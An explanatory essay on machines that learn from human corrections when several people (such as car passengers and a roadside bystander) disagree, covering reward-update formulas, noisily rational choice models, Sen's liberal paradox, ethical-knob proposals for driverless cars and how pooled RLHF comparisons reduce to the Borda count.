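# Whose preferences count when several people correct the same machine

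## How a machine learns from corrections, and what changes with several people

Learning from corrections is a family of methods in robotics and machine learning by which a machine works out what a person wants from that person's interventions. When someone drags a robot arm away from a laptop, turns down the speed of a driverless car or hits a stop button, the machine uses that as evidence about how to behave from then on. A correction can be any signal that the machine should act differently, including a spoken order or a bad rating after a ride. These methods are useful because hardly anyone can write down in advance everything that makes a motion good or bad, but most people can see when a robot is getting something wrong and nudge it towards something better.

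Most of this research assumes one person and one machine, but many machines deal with several people at once. For example, three people might share a driverless car on a road where the limit is 130 km/h. A wants to travel at 90, B at 100 and C at 130. All three speeds are legal, but the car can drive at only one of them. Similarly, two people might stand on either side of a robot arm that is carrying a cup across a table, each pushing the arm towards the other person. If the arm learns from pushes, the two people are teaching it contradictory lessons.

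### From a push to new weights

Robot controllers traditionally treat a push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the most common design, the arm behaves like a spring, yielding to the hand and returning to its planned path once the hand lets go. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) starts from the observation that people often push a robot because it is doing the job wrong. If the arm springs back, it will go on doing the job wrong and the person will have to push again.

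The running example is a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee to a table, holding it higher above the table than the person sitting there would like. The arm measures a few features of every trajectory (the whole path from start to finish), such as how high the mug travels, how far it tilts and how long the path is. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get the trajectory's score. This scoring rule is the reward function, the machine's numerical estimate of how good each outcome is. The arm plans whichever trajectory scores highest. The person has weights in mind too, but the arm has no direct access to them.

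When the person pushes, the arm first works out what trajectory the push implies. It bends the planned path at the moment of contact, keeps both ends fixed and smooths the bend over the neighbouring stretch. Then it compares the features of the bent path with those of the planned one and shifts the weights in proportion to the difference:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + α (Φ(ξₕ) − Φ(ξᵣ))

θₜ is the list of weights before the correction, and θₜ₊₁ is the list after it. ξᵣ is the trajectory the robot had planned, and ξₕ is the corrected trajectory that the human's push implies. Φ adds up each feature along a trajectory. The learning rate α is a positive number that sets how far one correction moves the weights. If the corrected trajectory has more of some feature than the planned one, the weight on that feature goes up. The formula approximates the weights that make the corrected trajectory outscore the planned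 one by the most, given a penalty for moving away from the weights the robot began with. A larger α means a weaker penalty.

The car can illustrate the arithmetic, using invented features and numbers. Suppose the car, with only B aboard, rates its speed on "pace", which is the speed divided by 130, and "calm", which is 1 minus the square of pace. It starts with a weight of 1 on pace and 0.5 on calm, which makes 130 km/h the best-scoring speed. B turns the speed down to 100. Pace drops by 0.23, from 1 to 0.77, and calm rises from 0 to 0.41. With α at 0.2, the new weight on pace is 1 − 0.2 × 0.23 = 0.954 and the new weight on calm is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.41 = 0.582. The best-scoring speed is now about 107 km/h, so B has to correct the car again. The second correction brings the best-scoring speed to about 103.

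This works well enough with real people. Losey and colleagues had ten participants correct both kinds of arm. When the arm learned, participants used significantly less force and spent less time pushing. They rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, against 1.7 for the arm that sprang back, but did not find it any more predictable. The researchers had picked the right answer for each task and shown it to the participants beforehand, so everyone was teaching the same objective, and the experiment did not test what happens when people want different things.

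Even a single push is hard to interpret because it changes several features at once. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) point out in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* that dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table edge, lengthens its path and alters its posture. Any of these could be the reason for the drag. When they put a cup next to the laptop in their simulated scene, none of the learning models they tried could infer from arm movements alone that the laptop was what mattered. One remedy is to update only the feature that changed most. Losey and colleagues tested this on twelve people and found that it helped when two features needed fixing. When only one feature was wrong, the results were mixed, because the arm correctly left the cup's angle alone but learned the right height less well.

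A correction is also limited evidence of what a person wants, because the corrected path may not be the one they would have liked best. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used 876 corrections that 120 people had given a robot arm, and took each one to show only that the person preferred the corrected path to the one it replaced. They also used the timing of the corrections, assuming that a person finds the robot's behaviour steadily worse until they step in. How people corrected was more useful for inferring the task's goal, while the timing was more useful for predicting when they would step in. The models did about as well on people who were not in the training data, which suggests that people correct in similar ways, but not that they want similar things.

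Silence can carry information, as timing does. In *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021) applied much the same kind of update to a simulated small robot car, using steering choices, comparisons or rough instructions such as "avoid doors" as feedback. Their method treats the car's action as good enough when the teacher does nothing. That is a fair guess with one teacher, but with three occupants, A's silence after C speeds up the car might mean that A agrees, is being polite or is asleep.

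### Why inconsistency counts as noise

All of these methods need some account of how a person's choices relate to what the person wants. The usual one is the noisily rational model: people choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put it in a form that covers almost every kind of correction. A person picks option c with probability

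P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

where r(c) is the reward of the robot behaviour that option c leads to, and the sum runs over every option c′ that the person could have picked. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better options. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost never errs. Say that 100 km/h is worth one unit of reward more to B than 130. Offered the two, B picks 100 about 73% of the time if β is 1, and about 95% of the time if β is 3.

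The machine can learn from a choice even when nobody has laid out the options. Somebody who hits the off switch could have left the robot alone, so the machine compares stopping at that point with carrying on as planned, and infers that stopping was probably better. The same formula handles pushes and spoken instructions, and it is still standard. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses it for demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. With five pieces of feedback of each kind, the stops narrowed down the reward function least; a stop shows that something was wrong but gives little information about what.

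People's judgments do vary when repeated. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of chatbot answers, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. When they had first called one answer much better, they preferred it again 73.9% of the time. When they had called it slightly better, they did so 58.6% of the time, not far above chance. Ten people is a small sample, and a car's speed may be easier to judge than a chatbot's prose, but people still shouldn't be expected to repeat their corrections exactly. So if B asks for 100 km/h on Monday and 105 on Tuesday, the sensible reading is that B has one preference and expresses it imprecisely. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark in which people choose suitable actions for a robot, presents 20 scenarios to everyone twice and gives less weight to people whose answers change.

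Treating contradictory answers as error becomes a problem when they come from different people. In *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles*, Theiner, Hirt and colleagues (2025) learn a passenger's taste from pairwise choices and attribute conflicting answers to inconsistent judgement or measurement error. To speed up learning, they add a virtual decision-maker, a program built on recordings of human driving. They give its choices a much larger noise term because it will sometimes disagree with the passenger, whose choices should prevail. This is reasonable for a program that stands in for the passenger, but if a second human passenger were treated the same way, the car would treat that person's disagreement as error.

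The machine also cannot easily notice its mistake. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) had robots estimate how well their own set of possible objectives could explain a correction. They concede that a wrong set can fit the data fairly well, and that the robot then mistakes the remaining misfit for slight noise. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that assuming people are noisily rational when they err in some other way, such as by being short-sighted, can also badly distort what the machine infers, including in a driving simulation. Getting the type of error roughly right was often enough to repair much of the harm. But the presence of a second person is not a type of error, and a model of one person cannot represent it.

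### One passenger at a time

Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the one-person approach to driverless cars in *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*. They simulate a car on a three-lane highway that learns how much its passenger cares about speed, motion sickness and smooth acceleration. The feedback is an emotion score, which a real car might get from a cabin camera. They assume that the passenger prefers whichever of two drives has the higher average score, and they feed these comparisons into the noisily rational model.

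There are three simulated passengers. Alice cares only about speed. Bob trades speed off against acceleration and sickness. Zoey likes speed until the sickness passes a threshold, and then is miserable. Mo and colleagues tested each of them at three levels of susceptibility to motion sickness, which makes nine cases. In every case the car began with equal weights, made 256 practice drives of up to a minute and updated the weights after every eight, 32 times in all. At low susceptibility it ended up here:

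| Passenger | Weight on speed | Weight on motion sickness | Weight on acceleration comfort | Average speed in test drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.865 | 0.098 | 0.037 | 68 km/h |
| Bob | 0.135 | 0.806 | 0.059 | 62 km/h |
| Zoey | 0.874 | 0.093 | 0.032 | 68 km/h |

The average emotion score improved in seven of the nine cases, but the weights need careful interpretation. Alice and Zoey have nearly identical weights but quite different preferences, and the difference shows only when Zoey gets sick easily. In that case, one of her four test drives crossed the threshold, and her average score fell from 0.746 to −33.25. Bob's weight on motion sickness drops from 0.806 to 0.027 when the simulation makes him highly prone to it, which seems backwards. Acceleration also contributes to sickness, so different sets of weights can explain the same comparisons.

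Mo and colleagues learn each passenger's weights separately and assume that the car carries one passenger at a time, so Alice and Bob never ride together. If they did, the car would have two lists of weights and no instructions for merging them. Averaging the lists would be risky, because Bob's numbers suggest that such weights are an unreliable record of what someone cares about.

### What the designer now has to decide

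When several people are present, someone has to decide who may correct the machine. The coffee arm responds to anyone who pushes it. *COMMET* (2025), a home-robot system, instead treats another person's attempt to command the robot in the middle of a task as a type of conflict. A language model resolves the conflict by estimating what "the user" would prefer, based on five earlier cases, so the other person's command counts only as far as the user would probably accept it.

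With several people, the machine also has to know whose correction it has just received. Suppose that C boards after B's first correction, which left the car at about 107 km/h, and turns the speed back up to 130. The update formula doesn't record who made the correction, so it moves the preferred speed to about 125, just as it would if B had changed their mind. This is pooled learning, which fits a single reward function to everyone's corrections as if one person had given them. The problem is worse for the robot arm. If two people push equally hard in opposite directions at the same spot, the forces cancel, the planned path does not bend and the weights don't change, exactly as if nobody had touched it.

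Pushes at different places on a robot arm give its sensors more information, but that information is hard to interpret. Han and Kim (2026), in *Mixture of Flow Matching and Particle Filter for Proprioception-Based Online Contact Estimation*, say that estimating the number, place and strength of contacts from an arm's internal sensors is a largely unsolved problem, because different contacts can produce identical readings. Their method locates up to two contacts at once to within about a centimetre, but the robot still has to determine which person is making each one.

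Once the machine has learned each person's preferences, it needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns them into one choice. The average of 90, 100 and 130 is about 107, a speed that nobody asked for. The middle value is B's, and C may well ask why B's preference should decide.

Settling a conflict takes time, so the designer must also choose what the machine does in the meantime. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) have a robot learn less from corrections it cannot explain, which reduced unintended learning in their tests. A car could likewise learn less from corrections that clash. This would keep the conflict from distorting what it has learned, but the car must still drive at some speed while A, B and C disagree.

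## Who has a claim to be heard

A car's designer has to decide whose wishes count before the car can weigh A's against C's. The three occupants are the obvious candidates, but the speed also matters to people outside the car. Suppose D's car has broken down and D is walking along the hard shoulder to find help. D is a bystander, someone the machine affects but who did not hire, own or board it. A car has about twice as much kinetic energy at 130 km/h as at 90, so D has good reason to care whose preference sets the speed.

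Suppose also that C owns the car, B holds the driving licence and must take over if the automation fails, and A is getting a lift and is prone to carsickness. All four can claim a say, but on different grounds.

### Five grounds for a say

C can appeal to ownership. C bought the car, pays to insure and repair it, and is doing the others a favour. Owners normally decide how other people use their things, and anyone who dislikes C's terms can take the train. A moral version of this argument comes from the philosopher Jason Millar. As Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor report in *The Ethical Knob* (2017), he holds that a machine can act as a person's moral proxy, so users and owners should keep responsibility for its moral choices instead of leaving them to designers. Someone who pays for a taxi has a similar claim during the ride. But owning a car has never included a right to endanger people with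 it, and A can't get out while the car is moving.

A, B and C can all claim a say because they are in the car. They feel every bend, they know things about the ride that an absent owner doesn't, and none of them can leave. This rule is also easy to apply, because the car only has to detect who is inside. But it gives a sleeping passenger as much say as one who is about to be sick, and it gives D none.

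Having something at stake is another ground for being heard, since the point of a decision is to serve the people it affects. *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019) formalizes a version of this idea, under which a group may make a change if all its members prefer it, at least one of them strictly, and nobody outside the group ends up worse off. By that test, the occupants can agree on the cabin temperature without asking D, but they can't settle on 130 km/h among themselves if the extra speed leaves D worse off. Stakes are hard to measure, though. C might be late for an operation or might just enjoy going fast, and has a strong incentive to make the trip sound urgent either way.

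B can appeal to responsibility and competence. It would be unfair to blame B for a crash at a speed C picked, and B knows how to drive. Police officers and caregivers claim authority on related grounds. But the law partly determines who is responsible. Contissa and colleagues point out that if the user chooses how a car behaves in an emergency, responsibility for that choice moves from the manufacturer to the user. So it is circular to say that B should decide because B is responsible, if B is legally responsible only because B is expected to decide.

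Finally, D never agreed to the risk, whereas the occupants got into the car knowing that cars crash. The philosopher Tomislav Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, draws on Kant's rule against using people merely as means. He argues that he can presume a delivery driver consents to bringing him a pizza, but not to being run over so that his own car avoids a truck. Taken to the extreme, this argument would let any bystander veto any risk, and no car could move. A more workable version limits the risk that the occupants may impose on D. Somebody has to set that limit in advance, because D has no controls for correcting the car.

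Here is how the grounds apply to the four people:

| Ground | Strongest claim | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Owning or paying | C | 130 km/h |
| Being present | A, B and C equally | 100 km/h, if the middle preference decides |
| Having something at stake | D, then perhaps A | 90 km/h, or less near D |
| Being responsible or competent | B | 100 km/h |
| Not having consented | D | A cap on risk, with the occupants free to choose below it |

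The conflict is less severe if the grounds apply to different decisions. D's claim is a good reason for a speed cap, but a poor reason to let D choose between two speeds that are equally safe for D. Presence is a good reason for a say in comfort. Ownership matters most before the trip, when C decides whether to offer a lift. Some cases below the cap are still hard, such as whether C's ownership should break a tie.

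### How preferences change with the seat

A person's wishes also depend on their role. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested many designers' assumption that a driverless car should copy the way its user drives. Fifteen students first drove a 9.6-mile course in a simulator. In a later session, they rode as passengers while four simulated cars handled some of the same situations. One car replayed the student's own driving, one replayed another participant's, one drove aggressively, and one drove defensively. The students did not know that their own driving was among the four, and the researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering to keep them from recognising it.

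Overall, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. Nine of the 15 preferred a different style from their own on at least one task. Yet on each task, 80 to 93% chose the style they believed was closest to their own, and 46 to 67% failed to identify their own driving. The style they thought was theirs correlated strongly with the one they preferred (0.86) but only weakly with their actual style (0.40).

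The study is small, and its result is uneven. Twelve of the students were between 18 and 24, and the simulator didn't move, which may have dulled their sense of speed. The effect was clear on only two of four tasks: changing lanes with a fast car approaching, and turning left at a traffic light. On another lane-changing task, the students on average preferred more aggressive driving than their own. The main statistical test also treated about 60 choices from 15 people as separate pieces of evidence, which makes the result look stronger than it is. Still, the result fits earlier research, cited by Basu and colleagues, showing that people prefer lower speeds when they are not in control. If Basu and colleagues are right, how C drives is weak evidence of how C wants to be driven, and the car should learn from C's reactions as a passenger instead.

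The gap between roles is wider when lives are at stake. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) reports six online surveys of US residents. In the first, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a driverless car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The second survey, of 451 people, varied the number of pedestrians. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved.

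People approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but they were much less keen to buy one. The third survey asked 259 people how likely they were to buy certain cars, on a scale up to 100. When they imagined a family member riding with them, the median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised deaths. They still rated the sacrifice as moral. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms. The algorithm that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for a car to buy themselves.

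The remaining surveys asked about regulation. In one, the 376 respondents leaned, on average, against laws that would enforce such sacrifices, though they objected less when the law applied to an algorithm than to a human driver. In the last, which had 393 respondents, the median likelihood of buying was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for one that the government required to minimise deaths.

Later work complicates these findings. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) notes that in the third survey, people who imagined riding alone slightly preferred the car that minimised deaths. Since most cars carry one person, the conflict between what people think is moral and what they would buy may be rarer than the headline result suggests, but it would be worst in cars carrying several people. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by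 Utilitarianism* (2017), Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues had people drive a virtual car and found that they generally spared the greater number. One condition involved self-sacrifice, but no one was in real danger, and steering a virtual car is a different decision from choosing a car for your family.

There are also doubts about the method. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) warns against drawing early conclusions from public surveys, which might not capture the real situation. Bonnefon and colleagues said their own purchase figures reflected opinion when the issue was very new and might not last. Those answers are now eleven years old and came from people imagining a technology few of them had ever used.

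People in different roles do not always disagree, either. Landolfi and Dragan (2018), in *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*, asked people about a car that copies nearby drivers whenever they all behave alike, for example by driving slightly over the speed limit. People preferred it to an ordinary driverless car both when they imagined riding in it and when they imagined driving another car near it. Role matters most when protecting a car's passengers endangers people outside it.

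### Who may set a car's ethics

If people want one kind of car for themselves and another for everyone else, it matters who gets to choose. Contissa and colleagues explore leaving the choice to the passenger through a control they call the ethical knob. In altruistic mode, the car puts other people's lives ahead of its passengers'. In egoistic mode, it does the opposite. In impartial mode, all lives count equally, so the car minimises deaths. An earlier statement of the proposal, *Accidents Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, says outright that only the user or passenger should decide.

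Their case for the knob is largely legal. A driver who saves their own life at someone else's expense may be able to plead necessity, a defence for people who act in grave danger they did not cause. A programmer who makes the same choice months earlier is not in danger, so the defence may not apply. The knob returns the decision to a person whose own life is at risk, though that person might still have to pay compensation.

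Outcomes in real emergencies are uncertain, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a continuous knob. The passenger gives their own life a weight between 0 and 1, and an outsider's life gets the remainder. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of death and picks the action with the smaller result. Suppose the passenger's weight is 0.6, swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and going straight has a 70% chance of killing a pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and going straight scores 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, so the car goes straight, though it would have swerved if the weights were equal.

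With a weight of 0.95 on its passenger's life, the car would kill a pedestrian to spare the passenger a 10% chance of death. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law should accept this. They want each legal system to limit how selfish the settings can be, and they expect insurers to charge more for selfish ones.

In 2017 the philosophers Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller defended the opposing view, that one mandatory setting should bind everyone. As Bracanović recounts their argument, personal settings create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. In an invented example, every emergency sets one occupant against three people outside, and you are equally likely to be any of the four. Your chance of dying in an emergency is one in four if all cars minimise deaths and three in four if all cars protect their occupants. But a protective car is better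 for you whatever other people choose, because your car's setting affects you only when you are inside it. Everyone therefore chooses protection and is less safe as a result. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should require every car to minimise harm to all the people affected.

Contissa and colleagues reply that many people may refuse to use a car with a compulsory impartial setting. If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, slow adoption could cause more deaths than the rule prevents. The fall from 59 to 21 in Bonnefon's survey supports this worry, though stated intentions are poor evidence of how many people would actually refuse. But a higher insurance premium is a weak answer to the prisoner's dilemma. It makes selfishness more expensive, but C can still pay it, and D is not part of the arrangement.

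Bracanović rejects both positions. He argues that selfish settings treat outsiders merely as means, and that a mandatory setting does the same to anyone sacrificed under the state's formula, while also taking a moral decision away from individuals. In his view, a majority vote would not make this right. He would give cars no rules for choosing one life over another. The ethics commission that Germany's transport ministry appointed had also found it impermissible to sacrifice one person to save several. Its report helped prepare the country's 2021 act on autonomous driving, although Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, describes the act's treatment of such dilemmas as "(non-)regulation".

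A car probably cannot avoid the choice entirely. A car that always brakes and stays in its lane has no rule about whose life matters more, but its designer can still predict who will tend to get hit. Contissa and colleagues observe that when someone fixes a car's behaviour in advance, the usual distinction between killing and letting die loses its force. That seems to apply to a braking rule as much as to a knob.

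An ethics setting is personal only while one person is aboard, a problem the dispute mostly overlooks. Contissa and colleagues' formula can include four passengers, but it gives them all the same weight. If C turns the knob to altruistic, C is offering to sacrifice A's and B's lives as well. If C turns it to egoistic, the car protects A and B by putting D at greater risk, which they may find repugnant. The case for leaving the setting to individual conscience is therefore weakest in a shared car, where one person's conscience binds the rest. An ordinary speed setting raises the same problem because it also distributes risk, though in smaller amounts.

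### Personal and shared decisions

Some decisions can belong to one person. If B turns on the heating in B's seat, it affects only B. The car has only one speed and one route, so those choices affect everyone in it. The natural division is to let each occupant control whatever affects only that occupant and to use some joint procedure for the rest.

*Single-crossing dominance* (2019) explains why this division matters. Letting one person dictate the choice between two options makes sense when they differ only in something like the colour of that person's wallpaper. If the same rule applied to state surveillance, at least two people would each have to dictate some part of the policy, which is absurd. Letting A alone set the car's speed because A dislikes going fast would be the same mistake on a smaller scale.

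Designers can change which decisions are shared and which are personal. Cabin temperature is shared in a car with one heater but largely personal in a car with separate zones, and headphones make music personal too. Making more things personal is often the easiest way to settle a conflict, since nobody has to lose. But even seat heating draws on the battery, so it is no longer purely personal if it adds a charging stop for everyone.

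### Sen's liberal paradox

The economist Amartya Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that even very limited personal rights can conflict with what everyone wants. An example with two occupants shows how.

Suppose that the battery is low and has enough power to heat one seat at most. C likes warm seats but can see that A is shivering, so C would most like A's seat to be on. C's next choice is C's own seat, and the worst outcome is no heating. A thinks heated seats are unhealthy and wants both off. If one has to be on, A would rather it were A's, because C has a skin condition that heat makes worse. Their preferences are:

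| Occupant | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Neither seat on | A's seat on | C's seat on |
| C | A's seat on | C's seat on | Neither seat on |

If A and C each control only their own seat, the car must rank "C's seat on" above "neither", because C prefers heating C's seat to having no heating. It must also rank "neither" above "A's seat on", because A prefers no heating to heating A's seat. But both of them prefer heating A's seat to heating C's, so the car must rank "A's seat on" above "C's seat on". The ranking is circular, so whichever option the car picks, it has to rank another one higher. If A and C use their own switches, A's seat stays off and C's goes on, which both of them like less than heating A's seat.

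The theorem applies to any rule for ranking outcomes that must handle whatever preferences people have. No such rule can always follow unanimous preferences (the Pareto principle), let at least two people each decide between one pair of options, and also avoid cycles in its ranking. Rephrasing the rights doesn't remove the conflict either. Mapping Ignorance, a science website, reports a more recent result by the philosopher Hun Chung that the conflict persists even if each person describes the same events in their own terms.

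One way to avoid the paradox is to ignore preferences about other people's personal affairs. Julian Blau showed in 1975 that the paradox depends on meddlesome preferences, and here A and C both care about each other's seats. A car that counted only each occupant's preferences about their own seat would avoid the contradiction, but it would also ignore C's decent wish that A should be warm.

Sen instead concluded that unanimity should not always win. On this view, the car leaves A's seat off and C's on because those choices were theirs to make, even though both would prefer the same alternative. This protects each occupant's control but is an odd way to serve two people who agree.

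A third approach is to let people trade their rights. The philosopher Allan Gibbard developed a version of this in 1974. A agrees to heat A's seat, C agrees to leave C's off, and both prefer the result to what they would get by acting separately. The agreement has to be binding because A would still like to switch the heating off afterwards. Taking turns can sometimes produce the same result. If A has to choose first and can't undo the choice, A will turn on A's seat, foreseeing that C will otherwise turn on C's.

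Another option is to narrow the rights themselves. In *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025), a person's preference prevails only between options that leave everyone else equally well off, whatever happens. The paper proves that a right this narrow is compatible with a form of the unanimity principle. In the seat example, however, A and C would have no rights, since each is affected by what the other does.

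Of these, trading seems the best fit for a car. Each occupant controls their own seat by default, and the car changes that only when both agree to a swap. Designers should be warier of dividing up shared decisions this way, because everyone has reason to care about all of them, which makes the paradox more likely. Suppose A gets the final say on speed and C on the route. A wants to go slowly but cares more about taking the coast road. C wants the motorway but cares more about going fast. If each uses their authority, they drive slowly along the motorway, although both would rather drive fast along the coast.

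## What a machine learns when it treats several people as one

Suppose the occupants use the controls without discussing whose claim is best. The car doesn't identify who is correcting it, so it does pooled learning. Its rule here is simpler than the coffee arm's, to keep the arithmetic short. Each time anyone corrects the car, it moves its preferred speed a fifth of the way towards the speed that person wants.

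If A (90 km/h) and C (130 km/h) take turns correcting the car, its preferred speed never settles. It moves to about 107.8 km/h after each of A's corrections and about 112.2 after each of C's. Smaller steps only hide the problem. If the car moves a twentieth of the way each time, its preferred speed stays between 109.5 and 110.5, and an engineer reading the log might conclude that the car has learned its passenger's taste precisely, even though no passenger wants 110.

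If A corrects the car three times for every correction by C, the swing drops to between about 96.9 and 103.6, although neither has changed their mind. Over a full round, the car's preferred speed averages (3 × 90 + 130) / 4 = 100, so each correction works as a vote and A has three times as many votes as C. B, who wants 100 but hasn't touched the controls, has none. B gets the right average speed here by luck. When A and C alternate, B rides at about 110, and the car has no record that B minds.

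Timing matters too. Every new correction shrinks the influence of all the earlier ones by a fifth, so after ten more corrections a request keeps only about a tenth of its original influence. The car therefore ends up favouring people who complain readily, sit near the screen or happened to speak last. (It also rewards people who exaggerate, which a later section covers.)

### Comparisons and the Borda count

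A car could instead ask its riders which of two rides they preferred. Chatbot developers collect similar comparisons on a large scale for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a program learns scores that predict their choices, and the developers train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. Most of the theory of pooled learning comes from this work.

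The scores usually come from the Bradley-Terry model, which is the noisily rational formula with only two options:

P(a over b) = exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b)))

Here u(a) is the score of option a. Training finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable. If all the choices come from one person, the scores estimate how much that person likes each option. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when the choices come from several people and every pair of options is equally likely to come up, the learned scores rank the options exactly as the Borda count does. Under this 18th-century voting rule, an option earns a point from each voter for every other option that the voter ranks below it.

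For example, suppose five people share a minibus and can take route X, Y or Z. Three of them rank the routes X, Y, Z, and the other two rank them Y, Z, X. X earns 3 × 2 = 6 points, Y earns 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and Z earns 2 × 1 = 2. Y wins, although three of the five riders prefer X to Y.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof of the general result in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. At the best fit, nudging an option's score up or down cannot improve the predictions. It follows by calculus that, for each option, the model's predicted win rate, averaged over the option's opponents, must equal the average win rate in the data, which is the Borda score on a different scale. The predicted average rises with the option's own score, in the same way for every option, so a higher Borda score always produces a higher learned score.

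Fitting the model to the minibus riders shows what this does to individual pairs:

| Pair | Riders who prefer the first route | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 60% | 42% |
| X over Z | 60% | 78% |
| Y over Z | 100% | 82% |

The model gets each route's average right and every pair wrong.

Y is a defensible choice. No rider ranks it last, while two rank X last, and Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count tends to favour widely acceptable options over those with narrower but stronger support. But the minibus uses this rule because it came with the fitting method, not because anyone chose it.

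The winner also depends on which questions the minibus asks and which options it includes. All five riders prefer Y to Z, but if the minibus never asks about that pair, X wins 60% of the choices in both remaining pairs and gets the top score instead of Y. Now suppose that Z is just Y with a pointless detour. Without Z, X beats Y by three votes to two, but adding Z makes Y win. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to options with many close neighbours. It needs a measure of how similar two options are, which is easy to find for speeds but harder for whole rides that differ in route, braking and noise.

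The car learns a different speed from its three occupants' comparisons than from their corrections. If each occupant prefers speeds closer to their own ideal, A and C rank all speeds from 90 to 130 in opposite orders. When the car asks everyone equally often, A's and C's answers cancel, so B's answers decide and the car learns to drive at 100. If all three made equally many corrections instead, the car would average them and drive at about 107. An engineer who chooses between a speed dial and a questionnaire is also choosing how to combine the occupants' preferences, probably without realising it.

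### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the learning program's data. Examples include who gave the feedback, the day of the week, the goal the person had in mind, and random error.

Their main example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college in the United States. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. A minority need that information badly. The comparisons record which answer each student preferred but not how much it mattered, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out.

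Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always work out from pooled comparisons which option has the higher average value, even with unlimited answers. They also found that the learned ranking does match the ranking by average value if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option independently. B's requests for 100 km/h on Monday and 105 on Tuesday roughly fit this condition, so pooling them is fairly safe. Pooling is unsafe when people disagree, as A and C do when they share a car, because the difference between them depends on the option. The faster the car goes, the more A dislikes it and the more C likes it.

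Hidden context can also make one person look like several. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, studied a language model that can't always tell which strategy suits which question. They assumed a single standard of quality, unlimited comparisons and no errors, and treated each question as a voter. In their example, the strategy with the highest total value is never the best on any one question, and it doesn't win the Borda count. For any learning method, the best strategy can be better than the learned one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. A car that doesn't record the weather would have the same difficulty with a passenger who likes different driving in rain and in sunshine.

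### How much welfare can be lost

Suppose B and C slightly prefer a winding short cut to the main road, but the bends would make A sick. On a scale from 0 to 1, the short cut is worth 0.6 to B and C and 0 to A, an average of 0.4. The main road is worth 0.5 to B and C and 0.9 to A, an average of about 0.63. If all three answer consistently, two out of three choose the short cut, so a learner that pools their answers takes it, although the main road would have been 1.58 times as good on average. A method's distortion is the largest value, across all possible sets of preferences, of this ratio of the best achievable average welfare to the average welfare the method achieves.

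Human error can help here, because under the noisily rational model people make more mistakes when they care less. At a reliability (β) of 5, B and C each pick the short cut only 62% of the time, while A picks the main road 99% of the time. The short cut therefore gets 42% of all the choices and loses. As people answer more reliably, their answers reveal less about how much they care, and once β rises above about 11, B and C are consistent enough for the short cut to win.

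Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how large the loss can get. They assume that everyone values each option between 0 and 1 and chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model, with the same β for all. The machine can question an unlimited number of people, but it doesn't know who they are and may get only one comparison from each. It then picks one option for everybody, or one lottery over the options. Under these conditions, no method can guarantee a distortion below

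(β / 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

This is about 1.08 when β is 1, 2.5 when β is 5 and 5.0 when β is 10. One existing method, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the limit. It searches for an option, or a lottery over options, that no alternative would beat in a head-to-head vote. On the minibus it would choose X.

RLHF does worse in their analysis. If training can change the chatbot freely, RLHF's distortion is at least about β when β is large, and at most proportional to β². But developers usually require the trained chatbot to stay close to the model they started with. With that restriction, Gölz and colleagues found cases in which the distortion grows exponentially with β. If the two answers in each pair are not drawn independently, the distortion can be arbitrarily large even for a fixed β.

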